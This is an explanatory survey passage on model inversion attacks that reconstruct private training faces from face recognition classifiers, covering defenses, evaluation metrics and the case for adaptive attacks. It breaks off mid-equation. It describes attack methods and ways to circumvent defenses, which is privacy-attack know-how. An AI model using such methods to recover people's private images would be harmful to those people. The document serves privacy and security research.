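# Adaptive attacks on model inversion defenses

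## How model inversion works and how protection is measured

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine learning model to reconstruct information about its training data. In face recognition, the standard example, a developer might train a classifier on private photographs of a thousand people. The classifier is a network that receives a photograph and returns one score per person. An attacker who gets hold of this classifier (the target model) picks one of the thousand classes and searches for an image that scores highly for it. If the search succeeds, the image resembles a person whose photograph the attacker has never seen.

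Matt Fredrikson and colleagues published the first model inversion attack in 2014. They used a linear regression model for personalized medicine to infer patients' genetic markers. A year later, Fredrikson's group reconstructed faces from small neural networks, but the faces were blurry and the method failed on deeper networks. Attacks on deep networks followed in 2019. Researchers then proposed a series of defenses, many of which seemed to reduce reconstruction sharply. How much those results mean depends on how the attack works and how researchers score it.

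The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model inversion from three related attacks. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set. Model stealing copies what a model does. Gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from the gradients that participants exchange when they train a model jointly.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

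A model inversion attack aims to produce a recognizable image of a class, which need not match any photograph in the training set. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, compare the attacker, who reconstructs a face from what the model has learned, to a police sketch artist. They distinguish the features that characterize a person, such as hair color, wrinkles or the distance between the pupils, from the rest of a photograph, such as clothing and background. An attack succeeds if it recovers the identifying features, even if the image's style is completely different from the originals. Zhou and colleagues note that attacks usually recover representative examples or a subset of the training data, and rarely come close to recovering all of it.

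The attacker starts with the target model, the index of a class, and a supply of public images of the same general kind, for instance faces from the internet. They do not need to know who the people in the private set are. What they can do next depends on their access to the model, and Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MIBench*, sort attacks into three levels:

- With **white-box** access the attacker has all the weights of the model, so they can compute gradients, meaning how each small change to an input would change the scores.
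- With **black-box** access they see only the output scores for each image they submit, and have to search without gradients.
- With **label-only** access they see only the predicted class.

Most tests of defenses assume that the attacker has white-box access. Struppek and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that hacks and leaks are common and that a malicious cloud provider could read a customer's model directly. Developers also publish whole models for download. The assumption is sensible for a defender too, because an attacker who holds the weights can always ignore them and use only the scores.

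### The generative attack

The obvious way to invert a classifier is to start from an image and adjust its pixels until the chosen class scores highly, but on deep networks this produces unrecognizable images. Even a small 64 by 64 pixel color image has 12,288 values, and many combinations of them score highly while looking nothing like a face.

In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) solved this by restricting the search to realistic images. Their generative model inversion attack (GMI) has two stages.

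In the first stage, the attacker trains a generator $G$ on public images, which need no labels and need not include anyone from the private set. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, into an image. It is trained against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The pair is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Zhang and colleagues also add a training term that rewards the generator when different latent vectors give images that the target model represents differently. Without such differences, the attacker could not use the target model to choose among latent vectors.

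In the second stage the attacker leaves the generator fixed and searches over $z$. Qiu and colleagues give the general form of this search, which with $f$ for the target model and $c$ for the chosen class reads:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{id}}\big(f(G(z)),\, c\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

The identity loss $L_{\text{id}}$ is small when the target model assigns the generated image to class $c$. In GMI it is $-\log f_c(G(z))$, where $f_c$ is the model's probability for that class. The prior term penalizes unrealistic images. In GMI it is $-D(G(z))$, the negative of the discriminator's output. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.01$, which weights the identity loss a hundred times as heavily as the prior. The attacker's reconstruction is $G(z^*)$. Later attacks mostly keep this equation and change one of its parts: the generator, the loss, the search method, or $f$ itself,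 which the attacker can replace with an imitation.

Suppose the attacker wants to reconstruct the face of the person behind class 417 of a model that distinguishes 1,000 people. They draw a random $z$ from a normal distribution, and the generator turns it into a plausible stranger's face. The target model gives this face a probability of, say, 0.001 for class 417, so the identity loss is $-\ln 0.001$, about 6.9. The attacker then works back through the target model and the generator to compute how a small change in each entry of $z$ would affect the loss, and moves $z$ a short step in the direction that lowers it. This changes the face slightly, perhaps widening the jaw or darkening the hair. GMI takes 1,500 such steps, after which the probability is usually close to 1 and the loss close to 0. Because the outcome depends on the starting face, the attacker runs the process from five random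 starts and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested GMI on three face recognition networks that they had trained on 1,000 identities. A separate classifier recognized the right person in 28%, 44% and 46% of GMI's reconstructions. The rate was about zero on all three networks for the older pixel-by-pixel attack, even though the target networks assigned its meaningless patterns to the right class. As a control, the researchers also generated realistic faces from public data without consulting the target network, and the rate was again zero. GMI's success therefore depended on information from the target network, not just on producing realistic faces.

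Zhang and colleagues argue that a good classifier must contain this information. They define the predictive power of a sensitive feature as how much the model's log-likelihood for the correct label improves when the model can use that feature. They prove that a model with greater predictive power gives an attacker a distribution over the sensitive features at least as close to the true one as a model with less. The theorem assumes that the attacker has a fairly good estimate of how those features are distributed in general, which the public images supply. It does not address whether a given algorithm will recover the features, but it suggests that a defense that keeps a classifier accurate can hide only a limited amount of the information in it.

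The same study shows that differential privacy does not always prevent model inversion. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the finished model, which by definition limits membership inference. On a dataset of handwritten digits, GMI still extracted private information from networks trained with a very strict privacy setting ($\epsilon = 0.1$). Limiting the influence of one image does little to hide the features that all images of a class share.

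### The usual test bed and its three scores

Most high-resolution studies use the same few face datasets. The private data come from FaceScrub, which covers 530 celebrities, or from CelebA, which has 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities. Researchers keep only the 1,000 people with the most images in CelebA, about 30,000 images in all. The public data are usually Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 high-quality portraits that shares no identities with either private set.

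FFHQ portraits show whole heads against a background, while researchers crop the private photographs closely around the face. This mismatch makes the attack harder and more realistic than in earlier experiments, which often split one dataset into a public and a private half. Chen, Kahla and colleagues measured the difference in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, a 2021 successor to GMI. Their attack on a CelebA classifier succeeded 72% of the time with public images from CelebA and 36% with images from FFHQ. Older attacks also used smaller images, at 64 by 64 pixels, while recent ones commonly target models that take images of 224 by 224.

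The main score is **attack accuracy**. Researchers train a separate classifier, the evaluator, on the same private data and measure the share of reconstructions for which the targeted class is its top prediction (AttAcc@1). Some also report how often the class is among its top five. Random guessing would give about 0.2% on FaceScrub and 0.1% on the CelebA subset. The evaluator has to differ from the target model because, as the pixel attack showed, the target model can confidently assign an image to the targeted class even if the image doesn't resemble anybody. The evaluator is a substitute for a human observer, so its errors affect the score.

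**FaceNet distance** measures how closely reconstructions resemble the private images, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. FaceNet is a face recognition network that converts a face into a list of features. For each reconstruction, researchers find the private image of the targeted person with the nearest features, take the squared distance between the two, and average over all reconstructions. Lower values mean more leakage. Struppek and colleagues give baselines from the real datasets of 0.63 for FaceScrub and 0.66 for CelebA. GMI's reconstructions from one FaceScrub model scored 1.26, about twice the baseline. Comparing pixels directly would be simpler but misleading, since a face that has shifted or turned still identifies the person.

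The **Fréchet inception distance** (FID) compares the reconstructions as a group with the private images as a group. An image recognition network converts every picture into features, and the score measures how far apart the two sets of features lie, using their means and covariances:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_p \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_p - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_p)^{1/2}\big)$$

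Here $r$ stands for the reconstructions and $p$ for the private images. FID is the weakest of the three measures as evidence about privacy, because a low FID indicates that the reconstructions are realistic and varied, not that they show the right people. When Struppek and colleagues added a discriminator term to their attack, FID improved slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6, while attack accuracy fell from 94% to 79%.

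### Why a low score is ambiguous

High attack accuracy is good evidence of leakage if the evaluator is sound, but low accuracy can mean either that the model holds little recoverable information or that the attack failed.

The best attack of the time identified fewer than half of the faces, so Chen and colleagues asked whether deep networks do not memorize much about their training data. They built a better attack, which raised accuracy against the same network from 31% with GMI to 81%. The lower figure therefore reflected the limits of GMI. Zhang and colleagues had reported 46% for GMI on the same architecture. The two GMI figures probably differ in part because Chen and colleagues averaged over five restarts, while Zhang and colleagues kept the best of the five.

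An attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with privacy. The search may get stuck near a poor starting face because the gradients become too small to move it, or the generator may be unable to draw the target person's features. The search may also settle on an image that fools the target model. Struppek and colleagues show three reconstructions with scores close to 1.0 for the same person, none of which shares that person's characteristic features. A defense that makes such failures more common will lower the measured leakage, even if it removes no information from the model.

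Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, treat any measured leakage as a lower bound. A defender wants to know how much the best possible attack would reveal, but an experiment measures only the leakage from the particular attack it uses.

### The precedent of adversarial examples

This problem first appeared in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, often invisible change that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find the change by following gradients, much as in model inversion. For years, researchers proposed defenses that withstood the standard attacks but later failed against new ones.

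Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained a good part of the pattern. They examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which leave the classifier vulnerable but make its gradients useless for finding the vulnerability. They broke six completely and one partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, a step with no usable gradient. Under its designers' own attack, the classifier was still 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues used the encoding to compute the output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%.

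They concluded that a defense needs to be tested against an adaptive attack, built after the defense is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no limits except those of the stated threat model. They see little sense in capping the attacker's computing time, because a defense that only slows an attack down does not make the model more robust. They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reasons, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box attack even though the white-box attacker knows strictly more.

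By 2020, nearly all new defenses against adversarial examples came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nonetheless circumvented all thirteen defenses they picked from leading conferences, using only known techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple attack on the whole defense and adding complexity only if that fails. They say the loss must be chosen so that a better value always means a stronger attack, and that testers should tune the settings and try several optimizers, including gradient-free methods. They insist that no automatic recipe can replace this work, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

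Model inversion is in some respects harder to test than adversarial examples. With adversarial examples, anyone can check whether the classifier gave the wrong answer, and if the attacker is allowed to change the image without limit, a working attack must succeed every time. With inversion, nobody knows in advance how much a given model leaks, and whether a reconstruction counts as successful depends on an evaluator.

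Researchers have been slower to adopt adaptive testing for model inversion defenses. According to Smith and colleagues, recent defense papers often run the Plug and Play Attack (PPA) of Struppek and colleagues with its published loss and settings, even when the defense alters the gradients that PPA follows. Some designers have tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but Smith and colleagues consider this testing limited and therefore see a high risk that protection is overestimated.

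## How training-time defenses work and how their authors tested them

A training-time defense changes how the developer trains the classifier, so the protection is built into the weights. This suits the white-box setting, where an attacker can remove a filter that only alters the model's outputs. The protection usually lowers test accuracy, the share of new private photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

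The defenses in this section interfere with the attack at different points. MID, BiDO, TL-DMI and MIDRE change the features that the model learns, and aim to leave less information about a person's appearance in the weights. NegLS and RoLSS make the model's gradients less useful for the attacker's search. Trap-MID plants a false target for the search to find. This grouping is based on the main effect that the designers intended or measured, and some of the defenses probably work in more than one way.

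### Penalizing information about the input

MID, short for mutual information regularization based defense, is the oldest of the group. Wang, Zhang and Jia (2020), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, start from the fact that an attacker exploits the correlation between a model's input and its output. A classifier whose output did not depend on its input would leak nothing, but it would be useless. MID looks for a compromise by adding a penalty to the training loss:

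$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x))\big] + \lambda\, I(X;\hat{Y})$$

Here $L$ is the usual classification loss. The mutual information $I(X;\hat{Y})$ measures how much the prediction $\hat{Y}$ reduces uncertainty about the image $X$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes that information.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a deep network, because it involves the joint distribution of all possible images and outputs. Wang and colleagues therefore use a noisy intermediate layer. For each image the network computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, draws a random code $Z$ from the corresponding normal distribution, and classifies the image from $Z$ alone. The prediction cannot contain more information about the image than $Z$ does, so it is enough to penalize the information in $Z$. For one entry of the code, *Rank Matters* (2024), a later paper on defenses, gives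 the penalty as

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \log \sigma^2 - \mu^2 - \sigma^2\right)$$

This is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, which makes the code pure noise. An entry with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, which is precise and far from the average, adds a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore favors such precise entries only where they improve classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

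Wang and colleagues tested MID against GMI on 64 by 64 pixel CelebA images, and against several older attacks on simpler models. They plot most results as attack success against model performance, with differential privacy as the main comparison. One pair of face classifiers had similar test accuracy, 80.8% with MID and 81.4% with differential privacy. Reconstructions from the differentially private model kept many of the target's facial features, while those from the MID model looked almost completely different from the target. More accurate models leaked more under every defense they tried, and the paper says that MID only improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy and does not prevent the attack.

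Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for why differential privacy is a weak defense. Differential privacy limits how much changing one training record can affect the model, and $\epsilon$ sets that limit. To hide what the people in a dataset look like, a model would have to be almost indistinguishable from one trained on data with no link between appearance and label, which would typically differ from the original data in all $n$ records. The guarantee weakens from $\epsilon$ to $n\epsilon$ over $n$ changes, so $\epsilon$ has to be much smaller than $1/n$. For 30,000 photographs that means far below 0.00003, which requires so much noise that the model learns nothing useful.

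BiDO grew out of a complaint about MID. A classifier learns by making its output depend on its input, and MID penalizes exactly that dependence. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, demonstrated the conflict on a face classifier with a different measure of dependence. With a penalty weight of 5 the classifier reached about 85% test accuracy, and with a weight of 20 it reached about 0.15%. BiDO moves the penalty to the hidden layers and adds a second term that pulls the other way:

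$$L(\theta) + \lambda_x \sum_{j} d(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_{j} d(Z_j, Y)$$

$Z_j$ is the output of hidden layer $j$, $Y$ is the correct label, and $d$ measures dependence. The $\lambda_x$ term trains each layer to discard image details, and the $\lambda_y$ term trains it to keep information that predicts the label.

The more effective version of BiDO on faces uses a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $N$ images, the developer builds one table $K$ of similarities between every pair of images and another table $M$ of similarities between their layer outputs. The estimate is

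$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(K H M H)$$

where $H$ is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The value is high if similar images also produce similar layer outputs, and close to zero if the two tables are unrelated.

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO against GMI, KED-MI (the 2021 attack of Chen and colleagues) and VMI, which searches for a distribution of images per class. On a CelebA classifier, BiDO with HSIC cut KED-MI's attack accuracy from 75.9% to 46.5%, while test accuracy fell from 86.2% to 80.4%. KED-MI still reached 69.6% against an MID model with slightly lower test accuracy, 78.7%. On handwritten digits, BiDO cut attack accuracy from 42.5% to 4.4% with almost no loss of test accuracy. The VMI result is much weaker. Attack accuracy fell from 36.9% to 30.3%, with standard deviations above 20 points, and test accuracy fell by eight points.

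They also trained models with one of the two terms missing. Without the $\lambda_y$ term, test accuracy fell to 0.8%. Without the $\lambda_x$ term, which is meant to protect privacy, attack accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 31.4% with the full loss. Test accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 64.7%, which may explain some of the drop in attack accuracy. Still, the result leaves some doubt about how much of the protection comes from discarding details of the image.

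Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks*, found that BiDO has the side effect of making models overconfident about inputs from outside their training classes, such as faces of people they have never seen. An ordinary model was more confident about a random familiar input than about a random unfamiliar one 90% of the time, compared with 81% for a BiDO model. In an access control system, this overconfidence could let a stranger in.

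Their extension, BiDO+, adds a second training phase that teaches the model to recognize a large set of outside images as unfamiliar. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, models trained with BiDO+ accepted 55% fewer unfamiliar inputs than those trained with BiDO. The 2025 paper also reports better resistance to inversion at comparable test accuracy.

### Limiting what the private images can teach

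TL-DMI restricts which weights are trained on the private images, without changing the loss. In *Model Inversion Robustness*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) first train the whole network on a public dataset, such as ImageNet, a general image collection. They then freeze the early layers and train only the later ones on the private images. Many developers already start from a publicly trained network, so the defense often adds no work.

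The argument for freezing the early layers is based on Fisher information, which here measures how sharply a loss responds to small changes in a layer's weights. Ho and colleagues computed it for two tasks on the same network, using the ordinary loss for classification and, for inversion, the distance between a reconstruction's features and the average features of the target person's private images. The early layers mattered most for inversion and the last layers for classification. Early layers mostly detect general patterns such as edges and blobs of color, which a network can learn just as well from a public dataset.

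On a ResNet-18 classifier for FaceScrub, TL-DMI reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 88.5% to 22.4%, and test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.1%. Ho and colleagues froze only about a quarter of the weights. Since less accurate models generally leak less, they also attacked networks trained without freezing, which they had saved at various stages of training. PPA still reached 91.7% attack accuracy on such a network with a test accuracy of about 91%, so the small loss of test accuracy does not explain the protection.

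The results varied widely across attacks and networks. LOMMA, a 2023 attack that changes the loss and adds surrogate models, still reached 75.7% against a defended CelebA classifier, down from 95.7%. On another network, KED-MI fell from 86.7% to 73.4% when the attacker's public images came from CelebA, and from 57.9% to 15.3% when they came from FFHQ. A defense may therefore look much weaker when the attacker's public images match the training data than when they don't.

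The choice of public training data also affects how well attacks work. Ho and colleagues compared ImageNet with a public dataset of faces. Between two configurations with similar test accuracy, attack accuracy was 8 points lower for the one that used ImageNet. Layers trained on faces make the classifier more accurate when the developer freezes most of the network, but they also help the attacker.

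MIDRE (2025) changes the private images instead of limiting which weights they can affect. It uses random erasing, an established training technique that blanks out a randomly placed region of an image. The classifier learns to recognize people from incomplete faces, while the attacker wants to reconstruct a complete one. Because the position of the erased region varies, the classifier can still learn from every part of the face across the dataset.

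### Making the gradients less useful

Negative label smoothing (NegLS) changes only the labels used in training. Ordinary training asks for a probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence, asks for something softer:

$$y^{\text{LS}} = (1 - \alpha)\, y + \frac{\alpha}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the label $(1, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, found that this helps the attacker, and that a negative $\alpha$ does the opposite. With $\alpha = -0.3$ the label becomes $(1.2, -0.1, -0.1)$, which no set of probabilities can match.

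The model can never reach such a target, so training keeps raising the correct class's raw score. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is $p - y^{\text{LS}}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the class. With ordinary labels, the gradient shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1. The main experiments used $\alpha = -0.05$, which gives a target of about 1.05 for the 530 classes of FaceScrub. The gradient therefore still has a magnitude of about 0.05 when $p$ is close to 1, and the trained model is extremely confident on almost all inputs.

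A toy example with points on a plane shows why this could hurt an attack. Struppek and colleagues trained small networks to separate three groups of points, then moved a point from one group until the network was 95% confident that it belonged to another. With ordinary labels, the point took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive smoothing, it took 3,113 steps but ended only 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, it took 53 steps and stopped just past the boundary between the groups, far from any training data, because the network was already confident there and the search had nothing left to improve.

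For a ResNet-152 classifier trained on FaceScrub, NegLS reduced PPA's attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3% and raised FaceNet distance from 0.71 to 1.23. The classifier's test accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%. On CelebA, attack accuracy fell from 81.8% to 26.4%. Human raters who saw reconstructions from MID, BiDO and NegLS models most often picked the NegLS one as least like the target, in 48% of FaceScrub cases and 72% of CelebA cases.

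The protection depended heavily on the architecture, though. With DenseNet-121, attack accuracy was still 40.7% on FaceScrub, and on CelebA it fell only from 76.5% to 72.7%.

Struppek and colleagues then tested which part of PPA was failing. PPA picks promising starting vectors, optimizes them, and keeps the results that the target model scores most consistently. Attack accuracy fell from 83.3% to 70.2% when they used the NegLS model to pick the starting vectors and an undefended model to guide the optimization. It fell to 17.1% when they swapped the two models. The final selection made little difference. During optimization on the NegLS model, successive gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions.

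This looks much like the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described for adversarial examples. Another experiment in the NegLS study supports this reading. The researchers used a standard attack, which takes repeated gradient steps, to fool the FaceScrub model with small changes to its inputs. The attack succeeded 13.9% of the time when any wrong answer counted, but 98.5% of the time when it had to produce one particular wrong answer. The second task is harder, since every success at it is also a success at the first. The low figure must therefore reflect a failed search, and is little evidence of how robust the model is.

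Attacks that use the model differently also had mixed results. On smaller CelebA images, NegLS cut the attack accuracy of KED-MI from 43.6% to 24.1% and that of a black-box attack from 52% to 19%. The accuracy of a label-only attack barely changed, from 49.0% to 48.7%. Struppek and colleagues suggest that this attack was largely unaffected because it relies on distances to decision boundaries, whereas label smoothing mainly alters the scores. The accuracy of PLG-MI, which uses the target model to help train its generator, went from 71% to 72%. But its images were poor and nearly identical within each class, so the score probably overstates what the attack revealed.

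RoLSS interferes with gradients through the architecture. Many deep networks contain skip connections, which add a block's input to its output: $z_{i+1} = z_i + g_i(z_i)$. They make deep networks easier to train because they give gradients a direct path backward. Write $\delta_i$ for the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to $z_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\delta_i = \delta_{i+1}\,\big(1 + g_i'(z_i)\big)$$

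The 1 comes from the skip connection. Suppose, in one dimension, that each block's own derivative is 0.1. Three blocks then multiply the gradient by $1.1^3$, about 1.33, with skip connections and by $0.1^3$, or 0.001, without them.

In *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks*, Koh, Ho and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the path skip connections provide also benefits the attacker. They removed the connections from one stage of the network at a time and found that those in the last stage usually mattered most to the attack. Their defense, RoLSS (removal of last stage skip-connection), reduced PPA's attack accuracy on a FaceScrub ResNet-101 from 83.0% to 58.7% and the model's test accuracy from 94.9% to 92.4%.

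On DenseNets, which pass features forward by joining them to later layers, both attack accuracy and test accuracy fell further. DenseNet-121's attack accuracy fell from 78.1% to 24.5%, but its test accuracy dropped by nearly eight points. DenseNet-169's attack accuracy fell to 6.8%, with a test accuracy of only 72.1%.

Koh and colleagues offer two ways to recover accuracy. One weakens the last-stage connections, multiplying their signal by 0.2 in ResNets. The other trains with all connections for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and without the last-stage ones for the remaining 95. Both reduce the protection. On DenseNet-161, weakening the connections restored test accuracy to 93.8%, but attack accuracy was 74.3%, close to the 74.9% without any defense.

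Two of the RoLSS paper's findings imply that the defense changes what the network learns as well as limiting the attacker's gradients. First, the attack still found images that the defended model assigned to the targeted class with a probability close to 1, but many of them didn't show the right person. Second, the defense didn't work with RepVGG, a method that trains with skip connections and afterwards merges each block into a single layer that computes the same function. Merging gave no protection, and in one case attack accuracy was 85.2% before and 86.1% after. Removing the connections therefore helps only if the network also trains without them.

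### Planting a false target

Trap-MID (2024) is designed to control which high-scoring images the attacker finds, rather than to stop the attacker from finding any. For each class, the developer chooses a trigger, a faint pattern added to an image, and trains the model to predict that class whenever the trigger is present. The model also learns to classify normal photographs as usual.

An image can then score highly for a person either by resembling that person or by containing that person's trigger. If the trigger is easier to reach, the attacker's search will tend to end there and produce a face that scores highly without resembling anyone in the private data. The defense works only if the trigger is natural enough for the attacker's generator to reproduce.

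The method resembles a backdoor, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave when the input contains a trigger, except that here the model's owner plants it. Unlike MID or BiDO, the method does not rely on removing information about the people the model recognizes. It protects them only as long as the attacker prefers the decoy, so testing it against an informed attacker is especially important.

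### Comparing the headline results

The original papers used different attacks, image sizes and networks, so their headline figures can't be used to rank the defenses. Two of the papers share a setup because they come from largely the same team. Koh and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both used PPA to attack a ResNet-101 trained on FaceScrub. The last column shows the score they use to compare defenses, which is the drop in attack accuracy divided by the drop in test accuracy.

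| Defense | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 83.0% | – |
| MID | 90.9% | 52.1% | 7.7 |
| BiDO | 90.3% | 67.1% | 3.5 |
| TL-DMI | 90.1% | 31.8% | 10.8 |
| RoLSS | 92.4% | 58.7% | 9.9 |
| Weakened skip connections | 93.8% | 71.1% | 11.2 |
| Two-stage training | 94.2% | 77.3% | 8.2 |

The ratio is a poor guide to privacy. It ranks weakened skip connections above TL-DMI, even though the attacker gets 71% of the reconstructions right against weakened skip connections and 32% against TL-DMI. A defense that barely lowers attack accuracy can still earn a very high ratio if it lowers the model's own accuracy even less. On a smaller ResNet-34, two-stage training had the best ratio in the RoLSS paper, 31.5, but attack accuracy was still 81.7%.

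Results for older defenses also depend on who tests them. MID looks moderately effective in the table. In the NegLS paper, Struppek and colleagues also used PPA on FaceScrub, against an MID-protected ResNet-152 with 91.1% test accuracy, and reached 92.0% attack accuracy. The two teams used different penalty weights, which accounts for part of the gap. But even at the same nominal weight of 0.01, attack accuracy was 76% in one study and 88% in the other. The different architectures, or how each team added MID to a network it was not designed for, may explain the rest.

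### The designers' own adaptive tests

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks that existed before the defense. Ho and colleagues used seven, an unusually large number, and followed each attack's published setup. Koh and colleagues did the same with four. Using several attacks guards against a result that holds for only one, but none of these attacks was adapted to the defense it was tested on.

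Some obvious changes to the attacks would be easy to make. An attacker who knew about MID's random layer could replace each random code with its mean, which would remove the noise from the gradient. An attacker facing RoLSS could compute scores with the real network but add the missing skip connections when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of substitution to break thermometer encoding. It might not work against RoLSS, because RoLSS also changes what the network learns, but only an experiment could settle that.

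Trap-MID considers two attackers with extra knowledge. One knows that the model contains trapdoors, and a stronger one also knows the triggers. The stronger attacker provides the more informative test because it comes closer to having an adaptive attacker's full knowledge of the defense. It can try to steer its search away from the triggers.

The MIDRE paper also considers an attacker who knows which regions the developer erased. The attacker could erase the same regions from the generated faces, so that the model receives the kind of input it saw in training. In practice, an attacker would rarely have this information, so the test favors the attacker in that respect.

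Both tests adapt the attack by giving the attacker more information. An attacker can also improve the search with a better image generator, a different loss or a larger step size, without knowing anything about triggers or erased regions. A defense could withstand a better-informed attacker and still fail against one with a better search method.

Struppek and colleagues tested NegLS in this second way. They started from PPA's default settings for FaceScrub and changed one setting at a time, always attacking the same defended model. By default, PPA chooses its starting vectors from 2,000 candidates and optimizes them for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, which controls how far each step moves the latent vector. PPA's own loss, the Poincaré loss, measures distance in a curved space and is meant to prevent gradients from vanishing. They also tried replacing it with the cross-entropy loss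 that GMI uses and with a loss computed on the model's raw scores.

| Change to PPA | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 candidate starting vectors | 19.2% | 1.18 |
| Learning rate 0.0005 | 2.7% | 1.38 |
| Learning rate 0.05 | 19.4% | 1.26 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 23.6% | 1.01 |
| Added discriminator term | 12.0% | 1.22 |
| Loss on raw scores | 22.8% | 1.20 |

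None of these attacks came close to the 94.3% that PPA reached without the defense, so it was reasonable at the time to conclude that NegLS withstood them. The cross-entropy row should still have raised some concern, because that single change brought the reconstructions much closer to the private photographs, cutting FaceNet distance from 1.23 to 1.01. It also put the targeted person among the evaluator's top five guesses 55.9% of the time, up from 30.9%. The higher learning rate raised attack accuracy too, although FaceNet distance got slightly worse.

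Struppek and colleagues tested each change alone. They ran cross-entropy only at the learning rate that suited the Poincaré loss, and they tried the higher learning rate only with the Poincaré loss. The best learning rate can differ between losses, so these tests could miss an attack that needs both changes. They could also miss an attack that combines cross-entropy with more starting vectors. Struppek and colleagues explain that inversion attacks take a great deal of computing time, which limited how many settings they could explore. They leave open whether attackers could adjust their methods to NegLS.

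## Attacks with better image generators

The NegLS paper tests its defense with a version of PPA retuned against that defense, which has a different loss, learning rate and starting vectors but the same image generator. Attacks of this kind can only find faces that their generator can produce. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers improved the generator in several steps. Some defenses that look strong against PPA leak far more under the newer attacks, even with the same defended model.

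### How a generator cleans up the gradient

In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) plotted the pixel gradients that a white-box attacker gets from ordinary face classifiers and found that the gradients look mostly like noise. An attacker who follows them directly produces meaningless patterns, as the older pixel-by-pixel attacks did.

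The generator removes much of this noise. Let $x = G(z)$ be the generated image, and let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table of how much each pixel changes when each entry of $z$ changes. By the chain rule, the gradient for the latent vector is $\nabla_z L = J^\top \nabla_x L$. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the image by approximately

$$-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x L$$

Multiplying by $J J^\top$ removes every part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce by changing $z$ slightly. For example, a faint checkerboard across the cheek might raise the score for class 417, but a face generator cannot produce one, so that part of the gradient is removed. The part that widens the jaw slightly remains, because the generator can make that change.

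Peng and colleagues use an alignment score to measure how much of the gradient is usable. The score is the cosine of the angle between the pixel gradient and its projection onto the directions in which the generator can change the image. A score of 1 means the attacker can use the whole gradient. A random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, where $k$ is the number of entries in the latent vector and $d$ the number of pixel values. With 512 entries and a 224 by 224 color image, that is about 0.06. Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly above the random level throughout the attack, so most of the gradient was unusable.

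To test whether alignment matters, the researchers fine-tuned a face classifier so that its gradients aligned better with natural images. Attack accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, even though the classifier's test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. The increase is small, but less accurate models usually leak less. When the researchers pushed alignment further, test accuracy fell to 91.8% and attack accuracy to 69.7%.

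An attacker can choose a generator whose directions capture more of the useful gradient, even though they cannot control how the target model was trained.

### Generators trained for one target

In GMI, the generator mainly learns what faces look like. Chen and colleagues designed KED-MI so that the generator would also learn which facial features the target model relies on. They first run every public photograph through the target model and label it with the full list of probabilities the model outputs. A stranger's photograph might be labeled 30% person 12 and 10% person 340, with the remaining 60% spread thinly over everyone else.

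The KED-MI discriminator has $K+1$ outputs, one for each of the $K$ private classes and one for generated images. Its training loss includes the term

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x)\,\log p_D(k \mid x)$$

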